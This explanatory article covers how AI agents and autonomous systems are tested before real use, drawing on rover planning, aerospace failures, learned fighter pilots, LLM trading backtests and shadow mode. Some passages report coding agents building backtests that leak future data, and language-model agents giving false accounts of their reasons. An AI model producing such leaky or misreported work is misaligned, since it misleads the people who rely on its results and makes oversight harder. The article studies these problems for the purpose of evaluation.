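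Claude planned the Perseverance rover's drive using high-resolution images from an orbiting camera and slope data from digital elevation models, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). Claude identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then laid out a continuous path with waypoints, fixed positions where the rover takes up new instructions. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL engineers first gave Claude data and experience from their years of driving. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own draft and revised it. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format engineers had developed for an earlier rover mission. Between waypoints, the rover's own navigation system could steer around obstacles, but it cannot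 plan far ahead.

The engineers then ran the commands through a digital twin of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. NASA JPL says the purpose was to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software, while Anthropic describes a check of the rover's projected positions and of hazards along the route. Both may be right, since a simulated drive can produce positions as well as software status. The number of variables shows how much of the rover the engineers monitored, but a twin can produce that many values even if it represents the terrain wrongly.

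Human drivers reviewed the plans last, using images from the rover's ground-level cameras that Claude had not seen. These images showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. Anthropic calls the changes minor. The drivers based them on new information about the ground that more computation on the orbital images might never have supplied.

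Sand matters because a rover can drive into it and fail to get out. Engineers measure wheel slip as

$$s = 1 - \frac{v}{r\omega},$$

where $v$ is the rover's forward speed, $r$ the radius of its wheels and $\omega$ their rate of rotation. At $s = 0$ the wheels grip perfectly, and at $s = 1$ they spin on the spot. On firm, familiar ground, engineers can estimate slip from the slope. In loose sand it also depends on how strong the soil is below the surface, which a camera can't show. In 2009, the wheels of an earlier rover, Spirit, broke through a crust into soft material underneath. JPL engineers spent months driving a test rover in a box of artificial soil to look for a way out, but Spirit never escaped.

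Perseverance's twin could test whether the rover would accept Claude's commands and where they would take it if the ground behaved as modelled, but not whether a crust on the real ground would hold the rover's weight. The engineers estimate that planning with Claude will take half as long, but two successful drives are little evidence of how often such a plan would fail. They also don't show how much Claude contributed to the route, because the drivers edited it and the rover could still steer for itself.

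### Ariane 5 and the missing trajectory

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. It carried two identical inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and motion. If the active one failed, the main computer would switch to the spare.

Both units used software from the older Ariane 4, including a routine for aligning the sensors before lift-off. On Ariane 4 this routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the project kept the routine so the software on the two rockets would stay alike.

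The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a number above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value had always stayed within range. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large. The spare unit's computer shut down, and the active unit's followed about a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the nozzles hard to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket veered off course and air pressure tore it apart. Having two units didn't help because both ran the same code on the same motion, and a language model that judges its own proposals has much the same weakness.

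Two gaps in the testing left the fault undetected. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the inertial unit's specification, so the supplier tested the unit rigorously against heat, vibration and other stresses but never against the new rocket's trajectory. The closed-loop simulations of complete flights used many real components but simulated the two inertial units in software.

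The engineers originally planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992 for four reasons. They considered the units already fully qualified. Their test electronics could not produce signals precise enough to judge the rocket's navigation. A model could imitate failures that engineers could not trigger at will in real equipment. Finally, the units ran on a one-millisecond cycle and the simulator on a six-millisecond cycle, which would have complicated the connection and might have reduced precision further.

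The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still thought the decision risky. The stand-in was suitable for measuring how accurately the rocket would navigate, but it was a poor way to find out whether the real unit would keep working. In the board's view, the engineers should have put the real units in the loop and accepted lower accuracy, because they could study it separately by analysis and computer simulation. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software in a simulated environment with the trajectory of the actual flight, and it failed in the same way, which showed that the necessary test was feasible without a better model of the rocket.

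Engineers had also come close to finding the problem when they analyzed the code. They identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin, but the board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data.

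### Starliner's wrong clock

Boeing's Starliner capsule first flew to orbit in December 2019, without a crew, and was supposed to dock with the International Space Station. The capsule took its time from the Atlas V rocket too early, before the rocket had set the correct time in the final part of the countdown. SpaceNews reported that the capsule's clock was wrong by 11 hours. After separating from the rocket, Starliner followed instructions for a different point in the mission and missed the engine burn that should have put it on course for the station.

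NASA's summary of the independent review describes two other problems. While the capsule was still in orbit, NASA and Boeing searched the software for similar errors and found one in the sequence for discarding the service module, the section that carries the main thrusters. The software had the wrong map of which valve belonged to which thruster, so the discarded module could have struck the capsule. They corrected the error before the capsule returned. The other problem was radio interference, which repeatedly prevented controllers from sending commands.

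Aerospace America reported that Boeing sent electronics loaded with the capsule's flight software to Denver, where the rocket's manufacturer tested how the software and the rocket worked together during launch. But the run ended when the capsule separated, just before the wrong clock would have mattered. *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* reported that members of NASA's safety panel were surprised to learn that Boeing had never performed a full end-to-end integrated test.

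Boeing's programme manager, John Mulholland, explained the omission to reporters in February 2020. He said that a single run from launch to docking would take more than 25 hours, and that the team had thought it more sensible to test the mission in pieces. Shorter runs are easier to repeat, and when one fails, engineers know roughly where to look. But if one piece of the mission sets a clock that the next piece uses, both tests can pass despite a wrong setting, provided the second test starts with the correct time.

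The review called for 61 corrective and preventive actions, including end-to-end tests with emulators (programs that imitate hardware) close enough to the real flight system to reveal problems. Boeing later ran a full mission rehearsal before Starliner's second flight, and SciTechDaily reported that Boeing would do so before every future flight. Such a rehearsal should catch a wrong clock, and also a wrong valve map if the emulator copies the real valves. It would probably not have found the radio interference, because that came from outside the spacecraft.

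### Trusting a simulator for a stated use

An overall grade for any of these simulators would have been misleading, because fidelity depends on the question. Under NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024), teams assess both the simulator and the result they want to rely on. NASA developed the standard after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During that mission, engineers used a model to estimate the damage from foam that had struck the wing. The piece of foam was hundreds of times larger than those in the model's test data.

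The current revision contains 43 requirements, which cover what a team must do and report but don't prescribe methods. The team considers how serious the consequences of a decision are and how much the simulation influences it. A simulation that is the only basis for deciding whether astronauts can land safely needs far more supporting evidence than one that helps an engineer choose between two brackets.

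The team then assesses the factors below. The questions are illustrations for a rover simulator.

| Assessment | Factor | Question for a rover simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of the model | Data pedigree | Where did the data on wheels and soil come from? |
| | Verification | Does the program solve its equations correctly? |
| | Validation | Do real drives match its predictions? |
| | Technical review of development | Which outside experts examined the model? |
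| | Management of development | Can the team say what changed between versions? |
| Reliability of the result | Use assessment | Does the evidence cover ground like this? |
| | Input pedigree | Does the terrain map come from orbit or from the rover? |
| | Uncertainty | How far could the predicted position be wrong? |
| | Robustness | Does the route stay safe if the sand is a little softer? |
| | Technical review of the analysis | Did an independent driver check this plan? |
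| | Management of the analysis | Did the team use the right version and settings? |

The 2024 revision separated the two assessments. Earlier revisions had combined them, which made it easier for a model's good record to hide a weak result. For example, a simulator with years of accurate predictions on firm ground would do well on validation, but the use assessment would show that this record is little evidence of how accurate it will be on an unfamiliar dune.

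Teams grade each factor from 0 to 4. Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide from a software-testing company, describes level 0 as insufficient evidence. For validation, level 4 requires all of the model's outputs to compare well with data from the real system over its full operating range. For a rover, that range would presumably include soil soft enough to trap it, and collecting those data on Mars would put the rover at risk. Engineers may reasonably use a simulator with a lower grade, but they should know which part of the range they have no data for.

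The grades still depend on people asking the right questions. A reviewer who believed that the velocity value in Ariane's inertial unit had a large safety margin could have approved the unit under a similar scheme. The scheme helps by requiring somebody to write down the evidence for that belief, which makes missing evidence easier to notice. NASA (2026) has since added an appendix on use statements to the standard's handbook.

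### Learned pilots in a real fighter

Since 2022, the US Air Force has been testing machine-learning systems as pilots of the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to fly like other aircraft. Developers trained these systems in simulation. The systems are narrower than a language-model agent, but they can also behave in ways that nobody explicitly programmed.

In a 2020 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the winning AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. The first real flights followed over two weeks in December 2022. The Air Force Research Laboratory counted 12 flights, all against simulated opponents. During those two weeks, engineers could swap one AI pilot for another in minutes, and could update a system with flight data and fly it again within hours. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*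 (2023) reports no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results, which it does not quantify. DARPA skipped a planned intermediate stage with smaller aircraft, which saved at least a year.

The team then expanded the tests in stages. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how dogfights against crewed F-16s began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

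Such rapid software changes weaken the usual argument for envelope expansion, because a good flight is evidence about the version that flew. The team could accept this weaker evidence because the safety pilots on board could independently switch off the learned pilot. AFRL also credits a system that automatically cut off the AI when it exceeded set limits. The safety pilots never needed to switch off the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but 21 flights with changing software can't show how any one version would perform over thousands of hours.

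A later project, Have Remy, focused on the move from simulation to flight. In 2025, test pilot students and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents to evade missiles. They used simple simulators and varied the settings, a method called domain randomisation, hoping that the real aircraft's behaviour would fall within the range. Aerospace America reported that the best agents moved through simulators of increasing fidelity, and that at least five reached the final stage of about six live flights. The missiles were still simulated in those flights, so an agent's mistake could lose the engagement, but no weapon could hit the aircraft.

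Have Remy also tested monitoring software that measured how closely each agent's flying matched its simulated performance. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and quotes the company's claim of "robust sim-to-real transfer", again without figures. The flights still produced surprises, such as an agent that banked right and pushed the nose down to turn left, which lifted the crew out of their seats. If that manoeuvre also appeared in simulation, it transferred accurately and was a surprise only because nobody had looked at what the agent had learned.

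More recent tests also replaced the simulated target with a real aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports that an agent completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet.

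### How large the differences were

A test on the same aircraft with a human pilot provides a more exact comparison of model and flight. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested software that modifies a pilot's commands near a safety limit. For one limit they needed a model of the load factor $N_z$, the force on the pilot as a multiple of normal weight. They assumed that it follows the commanded value $u_z$ according to

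$$\dot{N}_z = \frac{u_z - N_z}{\tau_z},$$

where the constant $\tau_z$ sets how quickly the aircraft responds. In this equation the load factor moves towards the command and slows as it gets closer, so it can never overshoot. To keep the load below 4 g, the software therefore only had to keep the command below 4 g.

The pilot then pulled hard on the stick to try to break the limit. The software held the command at or below 4 g, but the measured load briefly exceeded that limit by a fraction of a g because the real actuators respond in a more complicated way than the equation describes. The overshoot did not contradict the mathematical guarantee, which applied only to the aircraft in the equation. Singletary and colleagues suggest either adding a safety margin or using a more detailed model. Engineers can choose the margin only after measuring in flight how far the real aircraft departs from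 the model.

Experiments with learned drone controllers illustrate the gap on a smaller scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) compared several controllers in simulation and in flight using $\int t\,|e(t)|\,dt$, where $e$ is the tracking error at time $t$, so that errors count for more the longer they last. This measure was 35 to 60% higher in real flight, but every controller still settled exactly on its target, so measuring only the final position would have shown no gap.

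Sometimes a simulation stops too soon. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a simulated run ended as soon as the aircraft reached its target, so training never covered what to do afterward. In real flights the aircraft kept flying, and in three of six flights at a stationary target it turned aggressively to find the target again.

The same experiment shows how to locate a sim-to-real gap. Early flights failed, and the developers couldn't tell whether the controller or the camera system was at fault. They bypassed the camera by giving the controller the coordinates of a virtual target, and the controller then succeeded. Ariane's engineers had also replaced a real sensor with a simulated one, but the fault was in the sensor they had replaced. Such a replacement is useful for finding a fault, as long as engineers put the real part back before anyone approves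 the whole system.

### What other developers can copy

Developers of general-purpose agents routinely make substitutions like Ariane's when they replace an outside service with a mock, a small program that returns prepared replies. A mock payment service may always answer at once, while the real one sometimes accepts a payment and then loses the connection before confirming it. An agent tested only against the mock may then pay the invoice again. Running the real service's software with test accounts is slower and harder to control, but it exposes the agent to faults that nobody thought to put in the mock.

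Tests should also continue past each handover, which Starliner's tests did not do. If an agent orders a part, the test shouldn't end when it submits the order, because the supplier may confirm a different delivery date after another agent has planned the installation around the old one. Developers can still test the pieces separately to find faults quickly, then run the whole task at least once with the states and clocks that the earlier steps actually produced.

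Engineers on the Perseverance team could also inspect and simulate the whole file of commands, because Claude finished the route before anyone transmitted it. Many agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last, so there is no complete plan to check. For the riskiest part of a task, a developer could require the agent to write a fixed script, then test that script and run it unchanged. This would make the agent less able to adapt. Perseverance kept some ability to adapt because its own navigation system could steer around a rock, though it could not choose a new destination.

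Have Remy's comparison of flight with simulation would also work for AI agents. Before each real action, a program can record what the simulator predicts, such as which files will change or how much money will leave an account. If the result differs, the agent stops until someone finds out why. The prediction must be specific enough for the result to contradict it, but no one needs to understand how the agent reasons.

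Envelope expansion is much harder to copy. Engineers can increase an aircraft's speed, altitude and load in small steps, and they have physical reasons to expect similar behaviour at neighbouring points. A developer can let an agent make small payments before large ones, but the difficulty may not grow smoothly with the amount. Correctly paying a hundred $100 invoices is only weak evidence that the agent will handle a $50,000 invoice correctly, because a fraudster has far more reason to forge the large one.

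## What replaying past markets can and cannot show

A trading firm can backtest a strategy by running it on exchanges' detailed records of past share prices, which is useful because nobody can calculate future prices from known laws. A backtest is quick and harmless, and anyone with the data can repeat it. However, the most common mistakes in backtesting make a strategy look more profitable than it is.

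### From old data to a score

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes rta-bench-1, a backtest for language-model agents that trade the shares of 56 large US companies.

1. The program collects what a trader could have known at the moment of decision, which is the close of every fifth trading day. The price history ends at that close, and a headline counts only if it came out earlier. If a timestamp is doubtful, the program shows the headline late rather than early.
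2. The agent receives this material, along with a list of its cash and holdings, and replies with orders. It starts with $100,000 and may hold at most ten stocks.
3. The program assumes that each order goes through at the next day's opening price. No real trader took the other side, so this is a guess about what the market would have offered.
4. The program subtracts costs. Each trade costs 0.05% of its value, plus a tenth of the overnight change in price, plus an allowance for the order's own effect on the price.
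5. The program computes a score from the portfolio's daily value.

A common score is the Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - R_f}{\sigma_R}.$$

Here $R$ is the strategy's return, $R_f$ is the return on something safe such as Treasury bills, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of $R$. A yearly ratio of 1 means the average gain over Treasury bills equals a typical year's deviation from that average.

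Small assumptions can change the score a great deal. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of one published agent on five stocks over a year. The agent's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after, although the published figures aren't enough to reconstruct the calculation.

The choice of stocks can also inflate an agent's returns. The 56 companies in rta-bench-1 are among the largest in the US today, and an investor at the start of 2020 couldn't have known which companies would still be large in 2026. Equal holdings in all 56 returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, so even random picks from this list would appear to beat the market. Wang therefore also compares each of an agent's decisions with random choices from the same list.

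### News that arrives too early

A backtest can overstate a trading rule's profits if it ignores the time of day when news came out. One simple rule buys a stock for a day after a headline reports better earnings than expected or a raised outlook. After disappointing earnings or a lowered outlook, it sells the stock short, which is a bet that the price will fall. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so they pair a headline from 16:05 with that day's closing price from 16:00. If the news is good, the rule buys at the close and profits from a price rise caused by news that nobody had yet seen.

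Wang found that the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade this way on data from 2026. When the program released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next opening price, the same rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed. Trades on those headlines earned an average of 103.0 basis points with the first method and lost an average of 8.3 with the second.

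These tests differed in both when the news arrived and the price at which the rule traded. Wang partly separated the two by giving two language-model agents the evening headlines early while still filling their orders at the next opening price. The agents earned no more than before, because the opening price already reflected the news. Their decisions in the affected stocks had no statistically significant edge even when measured from the earlier close. The leak that made the simple rule look profitable therefore helped the agents much less.

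General-purpose agents can also write backtests, and can introduce their own leaks. In *FINCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had four coding agents find market data on the web and build a backtest for an investor simulated by a language model, which revealed the details of the desired strategy only when asked. The agent delivered the right strategy in 25 of 120 sessions. In 11 of those 25, it used data from after the permitted date or let the backtest use information that was not yet available at the time of a trade. None of the 120 sessions produced trades that reproduced the reported returns. Across all sessions, including those with a model that had no tools, the simulated investor was satisfied 23% of the time, but a program found a serious fault in every session that satisfied it.

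Wang's program checks for leaks of future data by replacing every price and headline after a chosen cutoff day with random ones, then replaying the agent's recorded replies. If anything the agent would have seen before that day changes, later data must have leaked in. To test the program, Wang planted four kinds of leak in each of 12 recorded runs. With cutoffs at fixed points in the period, it missed three of the four kinds in every 2026 run, because no cutoff fell on a day when the agent made a decision. After Wang moved the cutoffs to decision days, the program caught all 48 leaks.

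### Models that remember the test period

This check can't detect what a language model learned in training. A model trained in 2025 was probably trained on many articles about which shares rose in 2022 and why, whereas a conventional trading rule contains no such information.

Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any market data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. They were right about the direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always picking the more common direction. For windows after the model's training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.55, so those answers may have been no better than chance.

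An agent may not use everything it can recall. When GPT-5.6 Luna forecast prices from market data, showing it the companies' real names did not improve the forecasts. Across 43 pairs of trading runs, agents that saw real names and dates earned 1.3 percentage points more on average than agents that saw codes, but they also held more stock.

Other evidence suggests a larger effect. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared their performance over half a year in 2021 and half a year in 2024. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods (13.79% and 13.35%), but in 2024 the agents' Sharpe ratios were 51.48 to 62.23% lower and their total returns were 50.18 to 71.85% lower.

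Li and colleagues also altered the agents' inputs, for instance by removing an earnings report or replacing the price history with a random one. Between 69% and 82% of the predictions stayed the same. An agent that relied on those inputs should probably have changed its predictions more often.

The fall in performance does not prove that memory caused the earlier results. Xu and colleagues point out that moving to a later period changes market conditions as well as how much the model saw of the period in training, and that two markets can rise equally even though quite different trades are profitable in each. The agents' developers may also have chosen designs that happened to suit older data, in which case performance would have fallen even if the model remembered nothing.

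Hiding names and dates doesn't reliably keep a model from recalling what happened next. In Wang's "blind" runs, codes replace company names, day numbers replace dates, and all prices start at 100. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which models worked out masked names and dates from small clues. Telling the models not to use knowledge of later events didn't stop them from recalling it.

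A more thorough remedy is to train a separate model for each year on text from before that year. Ren and colleagues report that a trading strategy based on such models had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 1.53 and 1.76 for two ordinary models. Even if memory accounted for the whole difference, more than half of the ordinary models' apparent skill would remain. But developers who want to test a particular commercial agent can't retrain its model this way. They need market data from after the model's training cutoff, which may cover only a few months if the model is new.

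### Paper trading and live arenas

Paper trading is a form of shadow mode in which an agent makes simulated trades at live market prices. The agent can't have already read about tomorrow's prices or see a headline before it is published. Live arenas test many agents on live prices at once, in public, and some use real money.

The drawback of a live contest is that it can't be rerun to check whether the winner was lucky. A model released next year also can't enter this year's contest. Developers can save the live feed and replay it later, but models trained after that may have data from the same period in their training sets.

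The samples are also short. If daily returns are roughly independent, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ years. One year gives a standard error of about 1, which agrees with Wang's data, where the typical 95% interval was 3.9 wide. LiveTradeBench, a live arena, ran for 50 trading days, which gives a standard error of about 2.2. A good strategy might have a true ratio of 0.5, which would be two standard errors above zero only after about 16 years of trading.

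Arenas also differ in how realistic their trades are. Xu and colleagues note that LiveTradeBench omits fees and the gap between buying and selling prices, and that DeepFund, another arena, omits transaction fees. Paper trades also bypass the software that sends real orders, the kind of software that failed at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

Backtests are long and repeatable but may contain leaks, while paper trading avoids leaks but is too short to show much. It makes sense to use both. A backtest can eliminate strategies that lose money even with the help of leaks, and paper trading can then show whether the remaining strategies behave as expected on new data.

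### The best of a hundred strategies

Backtests take so little effort that developers rarely run just one. They try different prompts, models and settings, then report the version that did best, and luck alone can make that version look excellent.

Suppose a developer tests 100 strategies that have no skill at all. Their true yearly Sharpe ratios are zero, but each measured ratio contains a random error with a standard error of 1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, one measured ratio falls below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)$, the cumulative normal distribution. All $N$ of them fall below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^N$. The expected value of the best one is therefore

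$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, N \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. For $N = 100$ this is about 2.5. For a single strategy chosen in advance, luck would produce a ratio that high less than 1% of the time. The expected best is about 1.5 for 10 strategies and 3.2 for 1,000.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction in 2014, the deflated Sharpe ratio. It first estimates how high the best ratio would be if no strategy had any skill:

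$$\text{SR}_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{Ne}\right)\right].$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the measured ratios across the $N$ trials, $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant and $e \approx 2.718$. With 100 trials and a variance of 1, the formula gives 2.53, close to the exact value. The second step compares the winner's ratio $\widehat{\text{SR}}$ with this benchmark:

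$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(\widehat{\text{SR}} - \text{SR}_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - s\,\widehat{\text{SR}} + \frac{k-1}{4}\widehat{\text{SR}}^2}}\right).$$

Here $T$ is the number of returns rather than years, and all the ratios are per return period, such as a day. The denominator adjusts for the skewness $s$ and kurtosis $k$ of the returns, because a strategy with occasional huge losses can have a misleadingly high Sharpe ratio for years. A result near 1 means that luck would rarely produce such a good winner. If the best of 100 strategies had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5 after one year of roughly normal daily returns, its result would be only about 0.5. It would need a yearly ratio of about 4.2 to reach 0.95.

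The hard part is deciding what $N$ is. Xu and colleagues describe an example with four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations. A developer who runs each one five times is choosing among 12 options when picking the best average, but among 60 when picking the best single run. The number of independent trials can be smaller than either figure, because two slightly different prompts may produce nearly the same trades.

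The formula also requires a count of every strategy tried. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of trading agents and found none that applied the deflated ratio or a similar correction. In one study, the developers chose the agent's risk setting based on its return during the test period. The reviewers selected the studies by hand, so they can't say how common this is. But a coding agent can now write and test hundreds of variants overnight, and unless a program logs every attempt, the developer may see only the best result. A simpler protection is to reserve a final period of data, test the chosen strategy on it once and accept the result.

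### Ninety-one runs without measurable skill

Wang tested six models from four companies in three periods: the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. To separate skill from exposure to the market, Wang fitted each run's daily return $r_t$ to

$$r_t - r_{f,t} = \alpha + \beta_1 M_t + \beta_2 S_t + \beta_3 G_t + \beta_4 W_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

The four factors are the returns from holding the whole market ($M$) and from favouring small companies ($S$), growth companies ($G$) and recent winners ($W$). An agent can earn all of these without knowing anything about individual stocks. The average return that the factors don't explain is alpha ($\alpha$), the usual measure of skill in selecting stocks.

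None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because a run needed an alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance. The average alpha across all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the true average is unlikely to be much above zero.

Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same industry on the same day. The agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices on average, while decisions made without skill would average the 50th. Returns alone would have been misleading. In 2022 all six models lost less than the market on average, but only because they kept more than half their money out of stocks.

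Luck also made it hard to rank the models. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026 the gap between the best and worst model was 8.7 points.

The backtest was much better at measuring how the agents behaved. In the 2020 crash, they cut their average share in stocks from 69% at the peak to 14% at the bottom, and it was only 42% after most of the rebound. In a separate experiment, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. Its share in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30.3 percentage points, but the effect on returns was too noisy to measure because returns depend mostly on what the market does. Since the share in stocks depends mainly on the agent's decisions, a firm can learn from a few replays whether an agent follows its rules, even if it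 would need decades of data to learn whether the agent can pick stocks.

These results come from small and mid-size models that answered one prompt per decision, without tools. They don't rule out skill in a stronger agent with its own research or private data.

### Prices that do not respond

A recorded price is the price in a market where the agent did not trade. A real buy order uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price up, an effect that traders call market impact. They often estimate it with a square-root rule:

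$$\text{impact} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the stock's daily volatility, $Q$ the size of the order and $V$ the average daily trading volume. Wang's cost model uses this form, while other versions multiply it by a constant fitted to real trades.

For a stock that typically moves 2% in a day, an order for 1% of the day's volume has an impact of $2\% \times \sqrt{0.01} = 0.2\%$, or 20 basis points. An order four times as large costs 40 basis points on four times as many shares, so the total cost is eight times as high. Even if the headline rule's 32 basis points had been real, a trader who bought and later sold 1% of the daily volume would have paid about 40 basis points in impact and lost money. For a $100,000 account that trades the largest US companies, the impact is close to zero. A strategy that passes a sound backtest with a small account can therefore fail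 with a large one.

The rule corrects only the price of the agent's own trade, and everything afterwards follows the recording. In a real market, other traders react to a large order, and they may copy the strategy until it stops working. A backtest of one agent also can't show what would happen if thousands of customers ran agents on the same model and sold after the same headline. Xu and colleagues cite a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body, that shared models and data could make firms behave alike.

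Simulated markets can represent these reactions. Many artificial traders, which may be simple programs or language models, send orders to a simulated exchange that sets prices by matching them. If the tested agent sells heavily, the price falls and the other traders respond. Researchers can add identical agents or remove some of the buyers to see whether a small fall becomes a crash. But the other traders are also invented, so Xu and colleagues say that developers need to calibrate the simulated price impact against real trades of a similar size. Such a market is more useful for finding how agents could destabilise each other than for predicting what one of them will earn.

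### What bank regulators ask for

Three US bank regulators issued new guidance on model risk in April 2026. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks still have to decide for themselves what controls these systems need.

For other models, the guidance describes much of what this kind of testing requires. Developers may test a model on data they didn't use to build it and on data from a different period. Before first using the model, the bank generally has experts examine its design and assumptions, and these experts should be independent enough to object. The bank also compares the model's outputs with real outcomes, for example by backtesting, and keeps monitoring the model as markets and customers change. The guidance isn't enforceable,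 and the Federal Reserve expects it to matter mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Language-model agents fit this process poorly. Ren and colleagues explain that existing oversight assumes that people can inspect a system's written logic and that the system behaves the same way until someone deliberately changes it. An agent may give a false account of its reasons or answer the same question differently twice. When the provider updates the model, the training cutoff may also move, so a test period that once fell after the cutoff may now be covered by the training data.

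In November, one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), gave its bank examiners a framework mainly for generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "super intelligence". OCC (2026) suggests basing controls on the harm an agent could do rather than on its sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts documents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no enforceable requirements for banks either.

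### Which other tasks an agent can replay

Replay works best when the agent's choice would not have changed the recorded outcome. An agent that forecasts electricity demand can be tested on past days, because demand would have been the same whatever it predicted. An agent that looks for fraudulent invoices can be tested on last year's, and later investigations show which were fraudulent. But undiscovered frauds will count as honest invoices, so the test may penalise an agent for correctly flagging them.

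SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, is also a kind of replay. Programmers restore a project to its state before a repair and let the agent attempt its own fix. This works unusually well because the old code still runs, so the agent can try something nobody tried at the time and see the result. But the model may reproduce the original repair from its training data.

Many business records are harder to use because databases overwrite old values. A customer's file may show today's address, credit limit and fraud warnings, but not last March's. If a developer uses that file to replay a decision from March, the agent receives information from after that date, just as the headline rule did. To avoid this, the company needs a history that records when each value changed.

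Past decisions can also determine which outcomes a company has on record. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. If technicians replaced a pump early, nobody knows how long it would have lasted. Off-policy evaluation can sometimes estimate such outcomes if people occasionally made the other choice in similar cases.

Negotiations and customer service are among the hardest tasks to replay because the recorded replies respond to what a human wrote. If the agent writes something different to a supplier than the human buyer did, the rest of the recorded correspondence no longer applies. Developers can instead give the agent the real correspondence up to some point and judge the next message it writes. But each test starts from a situation that a human buyer created, so it can't show how the agent would cope after several messages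 of its own, including any mistakes.

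## Shadow mode: recording what an agent would have done

Shadow mode gives the agent today's cases while somebody else makes the decisions. This avoids two problems with testing on last year's cases, which may no longer resemble today's work and whose outcomes may already be in a language model's training data. Paper trading is one example of shadow mode. Hospitals call the same method a silent trial, and some have published detailed accounts of theirs.

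### How a silent run works

A program sends every live input both to the person or older program that currently handles the work and to the agent being tested. That person or older program decides and acts as usual. The agent's proposal goes into a log with the input, the time and the agent's version, and nobody working on the case sees it. Reviewers later compare the two decisions, study the disagreements and, if the outcome is known, check which decision was right.

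Wang (2026), in *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*, describes the arrangement with two expressions. (This Wang works at the Chinese company Tencent and is not the author of the stock-trading backtest.)

$$a_t \sim \mu(\cdot \mid h_t), \quad b_t = g(x_t)$$

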